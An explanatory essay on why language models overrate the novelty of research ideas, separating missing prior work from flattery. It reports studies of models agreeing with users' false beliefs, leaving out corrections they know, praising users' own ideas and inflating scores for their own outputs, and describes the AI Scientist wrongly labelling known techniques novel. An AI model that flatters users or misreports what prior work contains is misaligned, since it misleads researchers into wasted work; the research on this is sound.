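# Flattery and missing prior work in language models' novelty judgments

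## What a novelty verdict is, and how it comes out too high

People increasingly ask large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) whether their research ideas are new. A novelty verdict is the model's answer, based on comparing the idea with earlier work. These verdicts are often too high, meaning the model calls an idea new when somebody has already written it down.

Suppose a doctoral student describes a method for spotting mislabelled training data and asks a chatbot whether it is new. The chatbot answers that the approach is original and worth a paper. Four months into the work, a colleague sends the student a three-year-old forum post describing the same method under another name. The chatbot's answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The post may never have been in the model's training data. The model may have been trained on some version of the post but failed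 to connect it with the student's wording. Or it may have made the connection and still given an encouraging answer because the student plainly hoped for one.

Documented cases suggest different causes. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They ran it on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and gave it the topic of energy-efficient recommender systems. The system produced ten ideas and wrongly labelled several as novel, including micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a textbook technique that updates a model on a few training examples at a time. Beel and colleagues attribute the errors to a literature search that relied on simple keywords. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because nobody was hoping to hear that micro-batching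 was novel.

It is much more likely for the people eggsyntax addresses in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They had developed a theory with a chatbot and wrongly come to believe it was an important and novel breakthrough. One reader commented that the warning "crushed and humiliated" them, but that they half-convinced themselves it didn't apply and carried on. They said the experts they wrote to never replied. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the theory was old, wrong or neither.

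### New compared with what

Novelty is a relation between an idea and a body of prior work. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, build a whole test on this principle. Write s(P, C) for the novelty score that a system gives to a paper P against a collection C of earlier papers. If someone adds a copy of P to the collection, the score has to fall:

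s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

The same must hold for a paraphrase of P. The score should also rise when the collection becomes less relevant to P, for instance when papers from a distant field replace it, and fall when the collection moves later in time. Liu and Zhai treat these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so a system that fails them isn't measuring novelty adequately, however well its scores agree with those of human reviewers.

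A verdict of "new" is therefore incomplete unless we know what the idea was compared with. The student wants to know whether the idea appears anywhere in prior work, which includes papers, preprints, theses, forum posts and blog posts. But the model compares the idea only with the prior work that reached it. Liu and Zhai sort existing systems by whether that work comes from a fixed collection, an open search, or only what the model retained from training.

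An idea can also relate to earlier work in different ways. It has an exact precedent if earlier work contains the same idea, in whatever words. It is a new combination if it joins known parts that nobody has joined before, and a new application if it uses a known method in a setting where nobody has used it. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives a usable standard for an exact precedent, which is a one-to-one mapping between the steps of the two methods. In that study, 13 experts searched for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. They judged 24% of the documents to be either paraphrases in this strict sense or significant borrowings, and the source papers' authors cross-checked the reported cases.

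People can reasonably disagree about whether a new combination or application of known methods is novel. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, use a five-point rubric that gives 1 to an idea whose every aspect exists in prior work and 3, "somewhat novel", to one that combines known approaches in new ways or applies them in new contexts. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, set a stricter standard. They instruct the model to act as a senior reviewer for a top machine-learning conference and to give no credit for trivial innovation, so a straightforward combination of known methods counts as not novel even if nobody has combined them before. In one case, the model first agreed with the human reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After it received papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination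 of existing ingredients". None of those papers contained the combination, so the verdict changed because the model applied a stricter standard.

So a novelty verdict mixes a question of fact (does prior work contain this idea?) with a question of standards (is the part that remains enough to matter?). Overrating in the plain sense is an error about the fact, and the clearest test for it is an idea with an exact precedent. Many real ideas are only partly new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most papers, even those people consider highly novel, are not new in every contribution. Its checker therefore splits a proposal into claims, about two and a half on average, and compares each with earlier claims. If the forum post contains two of the student's three claims, a good answer identifies those two and does not reject the third.

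### Missing knowledge and lenient grading

In the literature, a "judge" is a language model that scores or ranks ideas, whether it is the student's chatbot or a component that filters ideas inside an automated research system.

Missing knowledge means that the model judges an idea without the relevant prior work, because it never learned that work, does not recall it or does not find it. One source of the problem is the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Liu and colleagues deliberately test their main judge, which has a cutoff of January 2026, on disguised versions of papers that first appeared after March 2026, so that it is very unlikely to know the originals from training. A model almost certainly has not learned a paper from after its cutoff, but it may not have learned an earlier paper either, or may fail to recall it when somebody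 describes the idea in other terms. The student's three-year-old post predates any current cutoff.

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means searching an outside collection and giving the model the documents found. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes how the AI Scientist does this. A language model turns the idea into search queries, sends them to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, compares the idea with the papers it returns, and repeats this until it reaches a clear decision. Sternlicht and colleagues use judges without literature search by default, but they also test a simpler form of retrieval, in which the judge receives five abstracts of related work along with the idea.

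People miss prior work too. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's caveats about AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems. He notes that an AI has several times "solved" a problem that people had wrongly listed as open, and somebody later found the solution already in print.

Lenient grading is a different failure. The prior work is in view, no user has a stake in the answer, and the judge still calls the idea new. Schopf and Färber came close to isolating this situation. They supplied an average of about 25 titles and abstracts of related work with every idea. The models wrote justifications that closely resembled those of human reviewers, and then gave scores that diverged significantly from the reviewers' scores. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, trace such divergence to a systematic pull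 towards "medium novel". For an idea that deserves the lowest mark, a pull towards the middle is an inflated verdict. (For a brilliant idea the same pull is an insult, so "lenient" fits only the lower half of the scale.)

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports a related result that is weaker evidence. With no user to please, LLM judges rated research questions generated by language models as highly novel, while domain experts preferred the questions that real papers had pursued. But the experts' preference doesn't show that anyone had asked the generated questions before, so the judges may have misjudged the questions' quality without overlooking a precedent.

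### Flattery, and the quarrel over "sycophancy"

Researchers mostly call the remaining cause sycophancy, but they disagree on what the word covers. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. While 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, their ratings of 24 concrete behaviours diverged. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, and deference through tone or avoided criticism only 0.21. This disagreement also affects benchmark results. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model yields to a factual rebuttal, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how a model validates people who ask for personal advice.

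Ye and colleagues propose a taxonomy that separates deference to a user's position from deference to the user as a person. An inflated novelty verdict fits both categories. "My idea is new" is a checkable claim, so agreeing with it defers to the user's position. Agreeing also compliments the user's work, which the taxonomy counts as deference to the person. A model trained not to give in on factual claims could still compliment users too readily, and nobody can tell in advance which tendency will determine its answer to a question about novelty.

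Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy" because it suggests calculated insincerity for personal gain, and the studies they reviewed never measured how people perceive the answers. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that leave out human perception. They add that the line between sycophancy and ordinary personalisation is unclear.

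From here on, "flattery" means a shift in the model's answer towards what the user would like to hear, with the evidence unchanged. The term implies nothing about motive. A single verdict cannot show such a shift, so an experimenter has to present the same idea in a neutral framing, attributed to no one, and in a user-owned framing, as the user's own, and compare the verdicts.

The definition specifies "with the evidence unchanged" because what a user says can itself be evidence. Ye and colleagues describe an approach that counts as sycophancy only the part of a shift that exceeds what a rational agent would make by applying Bayes' rule to the same evidence. If a specialist with twenty years' experience mentions never having seen the idea, that is some evidence that it is new, and a small upward shift is reasonable. The statement "this is my idea" is, on its own, hardly evidence at all.

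### A chain of three chances

A simple model shows how the causes combine. Suppose that the idea already exists in prior work. For the judge to answer "not new", the prior work has to reach it, the judge has to recognise that work as the same idea, and the recognition has to survive into the answer. Call the chance of reaching the judge r. Call the chance of recognition, once the work is there, m. Call w the chance that flattery waves a recognised match through, so that the answer is "new" anyway. The chance of a correct "not new" is then r × m × (1 − w), and the chance that the user hears "new" about an old idea is

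1 − r × m × (1 − w)

Missing knowledge lowers r and flattery raises w. Lenient grading falls under m, because a judge that sees the precedent and treats it as a different idea has failed to recognize the match (or has set a very demanding standard for "same").

The following numbers are invented only to show the arithmetic. Let r be 0.4, m 0.8 and w 0.25, and take 100 ideas that all exist already. The prior work reaches the judge for 40 of them, and the judge recognises 32 of those as matches. Because of flattery, it still calls 8 of the 32 new, which leaves 24 correct verdicts of "not new". The other 76 users get a verdict of "new".

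| Change | r | m | w | Chance of "new" for an old idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 76% |
| Better search | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 43% |
| No flattery | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 68% |
| Better search and no flattery | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 | 24% |
| Perfect search, nothing else | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 40% |

In the first row, flattery accounts for only 8 of the 76 wrong answers, against 60 for missing knowledge. This is partly because the search is poor, and flattery can cause an error only when the judge has recognised a match. When r rises to 0.95, flattery accounts for 19 of the remaining 43 errors. Even a perfect search leaves 40% of answers wrong, half from failed recognition and half from flattery.

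An experimenter can measure r and m separately by controlling what the judge sees. Liu and colleagues reword a published paper as a fresh proposal, with four degrees of disguise that range from a change of voice to a new theoretical starting point. Each novelty check judges the proposal once with the original among the available papers and once without it. If a judge is shown the original and still calls the proposal novel, the failure is due to m.

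The chain simplifies by treating prior work as one item, whereas an idea that appears in many places has more chances to reach the judge. If each of three sources reached it independently with a chance of 0.4, r would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. Real sources are less independent, because a search with the wrong vocabulary tends to miss all of them together. The chain also assumes that a judge answers "not new" only when it recognises a match. But a judge can also give that answer on general suspicion, as when one in the study by Sternlicht and colleagues correctly described an idea as "a broad composition of known components" without any retrieved paper. Such answers make the true error lower than the formula gives.

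The formula also leaves out ideas that really are new, so a judge that answered "not new" to everything would bring the error in the table down to zero and be useless. Liu and colleagues found that the existing novelty checks which reject the most copies also tend to reject the most ideas that researchers later published.

Flattery can also act before the last step. It can lower r, if the user's hopes shape the search, and it can lower m. A judge that has found the forum post may tell the student that their version differs in some important respect when only the wording differs. An outside observer counting errors would record that answer as failed recognition, so an estimate of w alone can understate how much of the 76% flattery explains.

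## How a model misses work that already exists

A model can miss prior work in several ways, each of which lowers r, the first chance in the chain. Some failures come from the model's memory and others from its search. Any of them can produce a verdict of "new", but the rest of the answer often hints at which one occurred.

### Gaps in the model's memory

The simplest case is work that appeared after the training cutoff. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a benchmark of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October 2026 solved many of them at once. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 and no search tool would still present those problems as open. Its overview of the field would look sensible to the user but include nothing after the cutoff. Human verdicts also go out of date. *Enabling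 AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) points out that ideas people label "novel" today soon become established knowledge, so a test built on fixed labels grows less accurate every year.

A model can also miss a paper that came out long before its training cutoff. Language models tend to learn what appears often in their training data, and a thesis or a little-cited workshop paper may appear there once or not at all. The evidence for this is indirect. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to write research proposals with citations, the models typically cited a few well-known papers. Gupta and Pruthi also cite Asai and colleagues, who found that 78–90% of the papers cited by models without a search tool did not exist. Beel and colleagues saw a similar bias towards well-known work in the seven manuscripts that Sakana's AI Scientist wrote for them, even though that system could search.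 Only five of the manuscripts' 34 references were from 2020 or later, and a standard deep learning textbook came up frequently.

These observations concern models from 2024 or earlier, and none of them shows how likely a model is to recall a paper with, say, three citations. They do suggest that the user would see a list of classics, perhaps with some titles that don't exist.

In other cases the model has learned the work but doesn't connect it with the user's wording. Gupta and Pruthi describe a language model's proposal for estimating how uncertain another model is about its answers. The proposed method builds a "resonance graph". An existing paper has the same method step for step, but calls that component a weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of items in a network is connected). The paper's authors confirmed the match. A model that had learned the paper well could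 still fail to connect it with the term "resonance graph".

At first, a user can't tell whether a model has failed to recall a paper or never learned it because it was too rare. Trying the standard term for the idea should reveal which. If the model learned the paper, the term may bring it up at once, often with a remark that the idea is well known. Otherwise, the model gives only generalities.

### Tracing fifty documents to their sources

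Gupta and Pruthi's figure of 24% comes from a study designed to get past such disguises. They used a pipeline that Si and colleagues had published in 2024, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to generate five research proposals on each of 12 topics in language processing. They chose the topics to match the experts' specialities, and an expert scored three proposals per topic, 36 in all. Gupta and Pruthi added 14 documents that other researchers had presented as good examples: four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by the AI Scientist.

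Unlike ordinary reviewers, the experts were told to presume that each document was copied and to look for the source, using only papers available until April 2024. They scored the overlap from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that the document took a significant part of its method from two or three earlier papers. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

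Of the 50 documents, seven had a confirmed score of 5 and five had a confirmed score of 4, for a total of 24%. Including cases in which the source's authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. The confirmed share was higher among the showcased documents (5 of 14) than among the fresh ones (7 of 36), though the numbers are small.

The instruction to presume copying could have inflated the scores, and the source papers' authors did lower four of them by two points or more. The 24% already includes those corrections. Gupta and Pruthi think the true share is probably higher, because the experts had limited time. The study can't show how the overlap arose, though that hardly matters to somebody about to spend four months on the idea. The pipeline fetches papers before it generates ideas, so the model may have drawn on a fetched paper, reproduced one from its training data, or reached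 the same method independently.

Every document with a score of 5 had already passed an automatic check. In the pipeline of Si and colleagues, a model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, collects up to 100 papers, narrows them to the ten most similar and compares each with the proposal. This step discards only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi then gave the 12 confirmed documents to two other tools. OpenScholar, a search system that combines a language model with a large database of papers, suggested the true source for one of them. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, identified none. People had also missed at least one case. The experts who rated the novelty and feasibility of the "resonance graph" proposal for Si and colleagues did not spot the earlier paper.

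Gupta and Pruthi ran a second test with known answers to find out where the checks fail. They had GPT-4o turn 480 papers into disguised proposals, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |

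The first row is close to m, the chance of recognition, because no user was hoping for a favorable answer. Dividing the other rows by it gives a rough value for r. From memory, r is about 0.01 for Claude and 0.37 for GPT-4o. With a search, it rises to about 0.58 for Claude and 0.77 for GPT-4o. So for most of the missed copies, the model had not found the original to compare. Gupta and Pruthi also identify retrieval, rather than judging similarity, as the bottleneck.

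GPT-4o wrote the disguised proposals itself, which Gupta and Pruthi think explains its lead in the memory figures. The test also contained only copies, so a model that labeled every proposal a copy would have scored 100%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well recognize more papers from memory. The search figures probably overstate how well models of that generation perform, because a paraphrase of a single paper is easier to trace than a proposal from a system built to produce novel ideas.

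### A search in the wrong words

The 480 source papers came from a Semantic Scholar search, so the index contained them. When the check failed to retrieve one, the problem was in the queries or the ranking of the results. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* explains how this usually happens. A keyword search misses even important papers if they don't contain the exact keyword.

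This failure looks more trustworthy to the user than a lapse of memory, because the model lists real papers with working links and correctly explains how each differs from the idea. It then concludes that nothing matches, but that is true only of the papers it listed.

Beel and colleagues' test of the first AI Scientist is the standard example. The system labelled all ten of its own ideas novel, including micro-batching and hybrid matrix factorisation, which are both established techniques. It also labelled as novel the two seed ideas that Beel and colleagues had supplied, although they knew that neither was really new. One was adaptive learning rates. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method that saves energy when testing a model by adjusting how many times the test is repeated on different parts of the data.

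The system could search Semantic Scholar up to ten times before deciding whether an idea was novel, and each search returned up to ten results. Beel and colleagues suspect that keyword matching caused the misses. This is plausible for micro-batching, which a generated idea can easily describe in unusual terms. It is less plausible for e-fold cross-validation, because papers using that exact name were available on Semantic Scholar. The system still labelled the idea novel and wrote a manuscript that did not cite those papers. Either it never searched for the name, or it received the papers and they did not change its judgment.

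A design choice made matters worse. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment* notes that the system looked for a fixed phrase announcing its decision and counted the idea as novel if no decision came. A thorough search that found nothing therefore produced the same label as a search that ran out of rounds. The system didn't label every idea novel, though, and Beel and colleagues had seen it reject a few in earlier trials.

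Sakana has released a second version. In their survey of such systems, Liu and colleagues list the first version's ideas as "novelty-filtered", meaning that each idea goes through a separate check before its experiments. In the second version, each idea comes with a hypothesis, an abstract and a related-work section, and a person picks which idea goes forward. To test the second version's judgment, Liu and colleagues had to extract it from the prompt in which the model reflects on its own proposal. The human choice is a safeguard only if that person knows the literature, and a related-work section based on a poor search could wrongly reassure them. Google's AI Co-Scientist searches the open web, which may reach further, but Liu and colleagues could not run it under the same conditions because it is closed and they could not hold its search results fixed.

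### What the index leaves out

Better queries don't help if the source isn't in the collection. Semantic Scholar indexes scholarly papers, and OpenScholar's database consists of 45 million open-access papers. A post on LessWrong or a personal blog would normally enter such a collection only if somebody also released it as a paper. The doctoral student would probably never find the forum post through Semantic Scholar, however many times they rewrote the query.

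Preprints are in a better position. The e-fold papers were recent when Beel and colleagues looked, and Semantic Scholar already had them. But an index takes time to add a new preprint, so the latest papers are the most likely to be missing. The model is also least likely to know these papers from training, and they make up much of the literature in a fast-moving field.

Gupta and Pruthi drew all 480 of their sources from papers, so their detection rates apply to the kind of prior work that academic indexes cover best. Detection rates for blog and forum posts should be lower with the same tools, but how much lower is a guess.

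An index can also contain a paper but leave out the part that matters. The AI Scientist received titles, abstracts and other catalogue details. A judge that reads only abstracts won't find an idea that appears in an appendix or in one paragraph of the discussion. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment* tries to solve this by using the whole idea as a query to search for similar passages of about 500 words. Access to passages is not enough, though. In Gupta and Pruthi's second test, OpenScholar detected none of the 36 disguised proposals they tried, which could be due to missing sources, failed matches or both.

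Some evidence suggests that specialists notice these gaps. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment* reports that, during the development of its checker, experts judged 51 ideas with the help of the most relevant papers a search had found. The experts sometimes relied on their broader knowledge of the field because the top papers were often not sufficient. A user without that knowledge would see a convincing list of similar papers that don't match the idea, just as after a badly worded search. Rewording can fix a bad query, but finding work from a source the search engine omits requires a different engine.

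### Problems that were listed as open

People who keep records of what is known also miss existing work. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects more than a thousand of Erdős's problems and tracks which have been solved. "Open" on that site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier.

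In October 2025 language models began to find many such solutions. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, entered one of the problems and got back a reference to a solution. Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and the two used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. When an OpenAI executive announced that the model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, Bloom objected that it had found existing solutions in papers he hadn't known about.

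The mix-up itself overstated novelty. Anyone who trusted the website's "open" label would have called a solution to any of the ten problems new, because the database was missing the prior work. A model that consults such a list inherits its gaps, even if it searches perfectly and has no tendency to flatter.

The episode also shows models doing well at finding existing work, a task they often fail. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since that October, mostly through what it calls "a kind of souped-up literature search". François Charton, an AI engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World that language models have proven useful for finding similar problems or proofs in past literature.

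Several differences help explain the gap between this result and a detection rate of 1.3%. Sawhney and Sellke used a much newer model and asked it to find a solution rather than to say whether something was new. A mathematical problem also has a precise statement, so a person can check whether a paper the model finds really solves it. And the count includes only successes, not the cases where a solution existed and the model failed to find it, so it gives no value for r.

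Models have also solved listed problems outright. In the cases Tao mentions, an earlier proof then turned up, but that doesn't make the AI's proof any less correct. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that an argument is valid, but establishing that it is the first of its kind still requires a literature search. Many cases fall in between. Scientific American describes models that combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In the terms used for research ideas, these are new combinations, so a search for an exact precedent would correctly find none.

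### Work that nobody has published

No index can contain work that its authors have kept to themselves. A dispute over an enzyme system shows how this can affect a novelty judgment. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Roughly 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The system pairs a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template, with a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, calls the system a novel family. Its function is still unknown.

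Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had already seen the viral DNA pattern that Claude found. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute for CNN, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Mestre telling CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, adds that the team had studied these enzymes for four years and says it had known of the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but it had shared unpublished material with Claude while using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts.

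That last detail raises a separate question about how Claude came to the find, which nothing made public so far settles. Mestre told The New York Times he was concerned that the team's information had gone into training later models. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no previously published work describing the system.

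On novelty alone, both sides may be right. Anthropic's reply concerns published work, while Mestre's claim concerns drafts and analyses that outsiders can't yet compare with the preprint. If the drafts do describe the same system, a group in Copenhagen already knew about it, although it was new to the published literature. Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, so it claims to be first only with the array and the partner gene.

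A researcher in Anthropic's position who searched the literature would find related enzymes but no match, and could fairly report the finding as "new" based on that search. Only asking other researchers could have revealed more. Bot Mutiny relays a comment by Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, that "Many of us know about these systems." He may have meant the enzymes in general rather than this particular arrangement, but a phone call could have settled which he meant.

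## How flattery raises a novelty verdict

A chatbot can also call an idea new because the person asking clearly hopes it is. This can happen without a gap in the model's memory or a bad search, though flattery probably does more harm when the model knows little about the topic.

Flattery could take three forms in the doctoral student's case. If the student writes that they have found a new way to spot mislabelled data, the chatbot may accept that it is new and go on to discuss experiments. It may assess the method but score it higher than it would score the same method from a stranger. Or it may call a competent, ordinary method a striking, original insight. Researchers have mostly studied these separately, as agreement with a claim, favour towards the user's own work, and excessive praise. A model can show one without the others. For example, if it calls the idea brilliant but names the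 forum post that contains it, the praise is excessive but the novelty verdict is still correct.

### How training comes to reward agreement

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and so does the chatbot.

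In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that endorsed their conduct in a personal conflict or to one that did not. Participants rated the endorsing answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more convinced that they had been right. They also judged both kinds of chatbot equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. So people seem to reward flattery without noticing it, and the student may not notice it either.

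The same tendency appears in data developers have used for training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. A match with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

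Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a biased reward changes a model's behaviour. Suppose the user believes something false, for instance that an old idea is new, and let p be the chance that the model agrees before this stage of training. In their idealised version, training multiplies the chance of each possible answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the chances add up to one. Let a be the average weight of the agreeing answers and c the average weight of the correcting ones. The chance of agreement then changes by

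p × (1 − p) × (a − c) / (p × a + (1 − p) × c)

Agreement rises if a is larger than c. How much it rises also depends on p × (1 − p), which is largest when the model is undecided. With invented weights of a = 1.5 and c = 1, a model that would have called the old idea new half the time does so 60% of the time. A model that knows the precedent well, and would have called the idea new only 2% of the time, does so about 3% of the time.

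Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement when a user suggests or defends a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting answers more strongly by reward increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

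Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give a reason not to lean too heavily on this account. They compared answers in three public collections of human preferences. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. That doesn't make such data harmless, because a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may learn to agree with users in general. (The formula above can't capture this, since it treats every prompt separately.)

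Another possible source of flattery, besides human raters, is the language model that some developers use to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the grading instructions can favour agreement by accident. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for "supportiveness", without mentioning flattery, and the rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small Llama model under rubrics that emphasised one of 20 such values, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained under the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% when trained under the opposite ones. The difference is modest, especially since they had picked the 20 values for their likely effect.

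Training for a friendly tone has a larger effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025; published in Nature in 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals on factual and medical questions, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief. Two of the models were also retrained on cold versions of the same replies and stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, so the warmth caused the errors rather than the retraining itself. A company that only wanted a more encouraging chatbot could plausibly end up with one that also overrates novelty.

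### When the idea belongs to the user

A model can only lean towards the answer the user wants if something in the conversation indicates which answer that is. A user who asks "Is this method new?" reveals little about their preference, but calling the method "my idea" reveals more, since people usually hope their own ideas are new.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They repeated the request with an added remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument", or with the opposite remark. The assistants frequently gave more positive feedback when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. The test closely resembles a comparison of neutral and user-owned framings, except that the assistants gave general feedback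 instead of a novelty verdict. The study also measured how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much, and all five assistants are now long out of date.

Another of their tests shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and leave it out of the answer. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly. When a user asked for an analysis of one of these poems and named the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the mistake without correcting it. The equivalent in a novelty check would be a chatbot that could name the three-year-old forum post if asked about it, but discusses the student's "new" method without mentioning it. (The assistants also often abandoned correct answers when the user objected, a separate problem that matters most once a search has found something.)

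*Syco-bench*, a public benchmark, tests the effect of idea ownership more directly. Its attribution test measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt credits it to the user rather than to someone else. Three other tests measure whether the model sides with the user against a friend, moves towards the user's position, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differ substantially on each test, but their scores on one test are only weakly related to their scores on another. A model that resists delusions may therefore still overrate its user's ideas. According to the benchmark's documentation, the weak relationships could also mean that some of the tests don't measure flattery very well.

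In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) present the model with a bet between the user and another person, so the other person explicitly loses if the model sides with the user. Novelty questions involve a similar conflict, because credit for an old idea belongs to whoever wrote it down first. But that person isn't in the conversation, and often neither the user nor the model has heard of them.

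The closest result on originality scores concerns ideas credited to the model itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored the same content under a label that credited it either to the judge or to another source. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on all four qualities measured, including originality. Who actually produced the content made almost no difference. A label alone can therefore change an originality score, which is directly relevant to automated research systems that filter their own ideas. The result is weaker evidence that models flatter users, since a model that favours its own work may not favour theirs.

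Chatbots can also learn about the user from stored profiles and earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user directly before a message that invited inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else had little effect. So even if the student words the question neutrally, a chatbot with a record of their months of work on mislabelled data may give a different verdict from one without it.

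### Praise for ordinary ideas

Excessive praise is hard to measure because some praise is deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, handle this by estimating how much praise a contribution warrants and counting only the rest:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The warranted amount of praise rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the user. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves warm encouragement, but an engineer doesn't. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the measure to their own judgments of model answers, then checked it against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the method. It predicted the teachers' judgments considerably better than asking GPT-5.4 whether the praise was excessive.

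The models mostly praised the result ("that's a strong argument") and much less often the person ("you're brilliant") or the effort. Praise for the result is the problematic kind for a user who wants a novelty verdict, because "this is a strong, original approach" reads like an assessment of the idea.

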